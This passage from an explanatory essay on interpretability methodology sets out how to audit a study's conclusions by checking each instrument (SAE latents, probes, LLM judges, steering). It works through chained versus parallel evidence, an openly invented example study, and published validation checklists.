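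The checks also measure how good the tool is. After following up 50 leads, a researcher knows roughly what share hold up, which is the sort of gradual improvement Chang describes. This works only if the follow-up uses a different method and new data, and the researcher also reports the leads that failed. Hu and colleagues similarly treat a mechanism found inside a model trained on scientific data as a hypothesis about the world that needs evidence from outside the model.

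A tool used for exploration also determines what researchers never look at. In the 1970s, physicists designed an experiment to record an event only if it produced a high-energy muon. Weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, don't produce one, so the original design could not have detected them. The physicists changed the design to search for neutral currents only after others had stressed how important they were for theory. An SAE that misses rare features can mislead researchers in the same way, so they need another way to choose what to examine, such as starting from a behaviour the model shows and working backwards.

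## Auditing a finished study

Most readers encounter a measurement tool in a finished paper. They can't choose how the tool is validated and often can't rerun the experiments, but they can work out how much of each conclusion the reported evidence supports.

### The procedure

1. List the conclusions, including those in the title and abstract, and write each as one sentence. Decide which of the four claims it makes, from "the information can be decoded" to "the model represents this concept".
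2. For each conclusion, list every instrument it relies on. Include those that supplied material to the others, such as a language model that labelled a probe's training data.
3. Look for evidence that each instrument works on this model and this kind of data. Record whether it passed, failed or went untested.
4. Set aside the readings of any instrument that failed, and rewrite the conclusion so that it claims only what the remaining evidence supports.

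The first step often reveals a gap between the claim and the evidence before the reader has looked at any instrument. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* mentions research on a network that plays the board game Othello. Its evidence was that a linear probe could read the state of the board, but the name "world model" implies much more.

In the third step, evidence from a different model or dataset counts for less. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal latent that researchers found using chat data. It failed to generalise to ordinary web text in the same model, so a tool validated on the right model can still fail on the study's data.

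The fourth step can borrow terms from medicine's GRADE system, which rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low and gives specific reasons for lowering a rating. One reason is indirectness, which would apply to a probe validated only on a different model. A conclusion that relies on an untested instrument can stay with a condition added, for example "if the judge makes the same mistakes in both conditions, steering increases refusals". If the rewritten conclusion is about something new, it needs its own audit. Hu and colleagues similarly want researchers to apply their principles repeatedly instead of treating them as a fixed checklist.

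### Chains and parallel lines

Some conclusions depend on every instrument being valid. Suppose a language model names a latent, researchers steer the studied model along the latent's direction, and an LLM judge grades the output. A claim that the named concept changes the studied model's behaviour fails if the name is wrong, if the steering also changes something else, or if the judge misgrades the output.

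Parallel lines of evidence each support the same conclusion separately, so one valid instrument is enough to support it. Reading a circuit from a network's weights and recording its activations can be parallel lines of evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* considers a claim stronger when it has both kinds of evidence, because they fail in different ways.

If three independent instruments are each 80% likely to be valid, the probabilities are

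chain: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

at least one parallel line: 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.99

The conclusion of a paper that reports "three lines of evidence" may therefore be anywhere from nearly secure to about as likely wrong as right, depending on how the lines connect. The 0.99 is only the probability that at least one instrument is valid. That is enough if all three agree, but if they disagree, the reader still doesn't know which one to believe.

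Instruments that share a component are not independent. Suppose three instruments use the same language model, which has a 10% chance of applying the wrong definition of the concept. If it does, all three are invalid. If it doesn't, each has an independent 8/9 chance of being valid, so each has an 80% chance overall.

| Relation between the three instruments | All three valid | At least one valid |
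|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Shared component with a 10% chance of failing | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Always valid or invalid together | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Sharing helps a chain because it leaves fewer separate ways for the chain to fail, but it removes much of the benefit of parallel lines. In the second row, it raises the chance that all three instruments are invalid from 0.8% to about 10%.

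Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, explain how an LLM judge can miss another model's errors. If one GPT model grades medical text written by another, both have probably learned from much the same data and have the same gaps. The judge will then approve errors that neither model recognises, so agreement between the two could come from either accuracy or shared gaps.

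A shared dataset has a similar effect, because a probe and an SAE latent can agree by tracking the same confounder in it. The reader can find such links by asking what single mistake would make both instruments wrong.

### An invented study

The following study and its figures are invented. Researchers train an SAE on one layer of a chat model. They give a language model the conversations that most strongly activate one latent, and it labels the latent "distrust of the user".

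The same language model then labels 2,000 other conversations by whether the chat model distrusts the user, and the researchers train a probe on these labels. The probe is 91% accurate on new conversations, and its scores correlate with the latent's activation at 0.74.

Finally, the researchers have the chat model answer 1,000 borderline requests normally and 1,000 with the latent's direction added to its activations. The same language model, now acting as a judge, finds that the share of answers withholding help rises from 30% to 55%. The abstract concludes:

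> The model represents distrust of the user, and this distrust makes it withhold help.

One language model both named the latent and labelled the probe's training data, so the latent and the probe aren't independent evidence for the first half of this sentence, though the paper treats them as parallel. The second half holds only if the latent's name is right, the steering acts through distrust, and the judge detects withheld help.

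An auditor with access to the model runs these checks:

| Instrument | Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | Train the SAE with five other seeds | A close match in all five | Pass |
| Written label | Compare its detection score with shuffled labels and with the best rule that ignores the label | 0.86 against 0.51 and 0.60 | Pass |
| Probe | Train it on 99 copies of the network with random weights | 91% against at most 76% (p = 0.01) | Pass |
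| Latent and probe | Vary the user's credibility and the topic separately | Both follow the topic | Fail |
| LLM judge | Compare with human labels in each condition | Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 without steering, 0.88 and 0.92 with it | Pass |
| Steering | Add equally large changes along 20 unrelated latents | A rise of at most 6 points | Pass |

For the fourth check, the auditor writes 200 conversations of each of four kinds. The user asks about a risky topic, such as poisons, or a harmless one, such as library fines. In half of the conversations the user's story is credible, and in the other half it contradicts itself. The table gives the share of conversations that activate the latent, followed by the share that the probe flags:

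| | Credible user | User who contradicts themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Risky topic | 81%, 88% | 84%, 90% |
| Harmless topic | 6%, 9% | 8%, 12% |

Changing the topic moves both instruments by at least 75 points, while changing the user's credibility moves them by at most 3. When the auditor asks the chat model afterwards whether each user's story was consistent, it answers correctly in 94% of cases, so the small effect of credibility is probably not due to the model missing the contradictions.

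The label got a high detection score because the excerpts that activated the latent were about risky topics and the others were mostly harmless. A scorer looking for distrust would say "yes" to a question about poisons, so the label predicted which excerpts activated the latent even though it was wrong. The latent and the probe agreed for the same reason. In the probe's training data, 93% of the conversations labelled "distrust" were about risky topics, compared with 7% of the rest. If the researchers had published the labels, a reader could have found this by counting, without running the model.

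The steering result survives. The judge is the same language model that supplied the bad labels, but here it had a different question to answer, and people checked its verdicts in both conditions. With 100 human-labelled answers of each kind per condition, the Rogan–Gladen correction changes the rates from 30% and 55% to 29% and 59%. The increase is 29 points, plus or minus about 8.5. The conclusion now reads:

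> On borderline requests, about 29% of answers withhold help. Adding this latent's direction at the tested strength raises that share to about 59%. The latent responds much more to the topic than to the user's credibility. The study does not establish that the model represents distrust of the user, or that distrust affects its answers.

Before renaming the latent "risky topic" and keeping the rest of their explanation, the researchers would need to test the new name, for example on harmless texts that mention poison. The original test only compared topic with credibility, and the latent may respond to alarming words in any context. To recover the original claim, they would have to train a new probe on conversations where topic and credibility vary separately, then test and steer with that probe.

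### How often validation is missing

Li, Akhtar and colleagues screened 11,727 studies and reviewed the 49 that used LLM judges in healthcare. They found no test of the judge for bias in 36 of them. Only three studies tested whether the order of answers affected the verdict, and one tested whether their length did. None tested the effect of format or whether verdicts were stable over time.

Thirteen of the 49 studies used no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three. Agreement among experts could also be modest. On MedHELM, a medical benchmark, a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.43 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A reader who saw only the 0.47 might blame the judges for a problem that is partly due to disagreement among the clinicians.

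These counts cover what studies in one field reported, so the 73% without a bias test is not an estimate for interpretability. The closest evidence for interpretability is Lin and Liu's audit of ten deliberately chosen papers. Besides the missing sections on assumptions, they found that seven papers offered no test that could have refuted their causal claims, while the other three offered a partial sensitivity analysis. Eight papers used a validation metric wholly or partly in place of an argument for causation, and the other two were about how such metrics fail.

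The coding was strict, giving only "partial" credit for falsifiability even to Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading patches. In the follow-up on 30 abstracts, the two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could also reflect unclear coding rules or the brevity of abstracts. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of papers, with at least two people reading each one in full.

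### Published checklists

Complaints about validation in interpretability predate these audits. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper objected that most papers introduced their own ad hoc evaluations, which let researchers choose measures that made their technique look good. He examined the four papers with "interpretability" in the title at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and thought none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. He included every paper that matched, so he couldn't have picked weak examples, but four is a small sample. He also judged the papers by practical usefulness, a standard that suits a debugging tool better than it suits one of the four, which mainly developed a formal logic.

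A shared checklist would leave authors less freedom to choose flattering measures. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) match common pitfalls with ways to check for them. For activation patching, they recommend trying several kinds of altered prompt, because the choice can change the result. For an SAE latent, they recommend checking how many instances of its supposed concept it misses. They deliberately keep the guidelines minimal and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

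Barez and colleagues propose a longer protocol, which scores a finding for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. Researchers who use it have to report all five scores, including the unfavourable ones. Its example baselines are random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes, but not a network with random weights, the comparison that undermined SAE explanation scores. Barez and colleagues concede that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that running everything could require too many resources for large studies. Fazl Barez is also an author of the papers by Lan and colleagues and by Lee, Liu and colleagues, so the three papers are not independent endorsements of common standards.

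The most specific criteria are those of Mechanistic Validity, from May 2026, which cover claims about circuits. The site names no author for them, so readers have to judge the criteria by their reasoning alone. *Measurement Validity*, the part about instruments, includes these cut-offs:

| Property | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Reliability across two sets of prompts | At least 0.7 |
| Lead over a random control | More than 0.10 |
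| Ability to rank real circuits above others (AUROC) | At least 0.80 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | At least 0.50 |

These numbers are conventions, and they don't always fit together. The page also calls an instrument discriminating if *d′* is above 1.5, where *d′* is the distance between the average scores of real and null cases, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, then

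AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a *d′* of 1.19, and a *d′* of 1.5 to an AUROC of about 0.86. An instrument with an AUROC of 0.82 would therefore pass by one rule and fail by the other.

Requiring a fixed lead of 0.10 doesn't account for how much the controls vary. Suppose a circuit scores 0.60 and random controls average 0.48. The circuit passes, but if individual controls range from 0.35 to 0.62, at least one does better than the circuit. A lead of 0.06 over 99 controls that all score within 0.01 of one another would fail, although it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Counting how many controls score at least as high as the circuit, as in the randomisation test, avoids both mistakes. The size of the lead still matters, but how large it should be depends on the claim.

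The criterion for calibration is the weakest. Authors meet it by comparing their result with one published value for the same metric on a similar task. In the page's example, a score of 0.48 is publishable partly because earlier studies reported 0.40 to 0.60. If those studies used an instrument with the same fault, the match shows only that the fault is common. Calibration requires a trusted standard, which most published interpretability scores lack.

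The qualitative requirements are better. Authors must test the instrument on an untrained network and evaluate a circuit on different prompts from the ones they used to find it. The page also gives wording for partial results, such as "Above random; reference calibration needed", which readers can use in the fourth step of an audit.

Mechanistic Validity gives a verdict on each of five dimensions instead of a total score, and says that a claim is only as strong as its weakest dimension. That rule is right when a claim needs all five, but it would be wrong for parallel instruments, because a failed probe does not weaken the evidence from an independent experiment. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the criteria to 26 attention heads that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. It calls this the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field, but rates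 the evidence as partial on measurement and weak on external validity.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud asks researchers to register a prediction before anyone generates the test data, then try the prediction on models they haven't used. An auditor can check whether the researchers took these steps, but can't add them once the study is finished.

### What to report, and what to do when an instrument fails later

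An audit is much easier if the authors provide the following for each conclusion:

1. The claim in one sentence, with the model, layer and data it covers, and a result that would have counted against it.
2. Every instrument it relies on, with versions and settings, and any language model or dataset that two instruments share.
3. Each instrument's results on null controls, known answers and surface baselines, or the words "not tested".
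4. Whether the instruments form a chain or parallel lines, and what would remain of the claim if each one failed.
5. The raw material, including the labels, the written explanations and the judge's verdicts on individual answers.

The fourth item matters most when somebody discovers a fault after publication. Lin and Liu describe a finding by Leask and colleagues (2025) that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Earlier papers had relied on SAEs recovering a model's true features without stating this assumption, so readers had to work out for themselves which conclusions the finding affected. It would cast doubt on a claim that some latent is a basic unit of the model, but not on a measured effect of steering along that latent.

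Lan and colleagues want to automate this work. Their proposed system would record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on. If an assumption proved false, the system would mark the claim as very dubious and alert everyone following it. They have not yet tested the idea with a community of users. The record would also need to show whether the results behind a claim depend on one another or support it independently. Otherwise, one failed instrument would lead the system to flag claims that have enough support without it.

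When an instrument fails a validation check on one model, the original researchers are in the best position to act. They can run the same check on their own data, because the instrument may still work on the model they studied. If it fails there too, they should correct the abstract as well as the methods section, and state which conclusions change and which don't. Publishing the raw material lets other people help. For example, with a judge's individual verdicts and the original answers, anyone can collect new human labels and recalculate a rate without running the model again.

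The correction also has to reach people who reused parts of the study. The invented study's 2,000 labels conflate distrust with risky topics, so anyone who used them to train another probe would have the same problem, even if they never used the latent.
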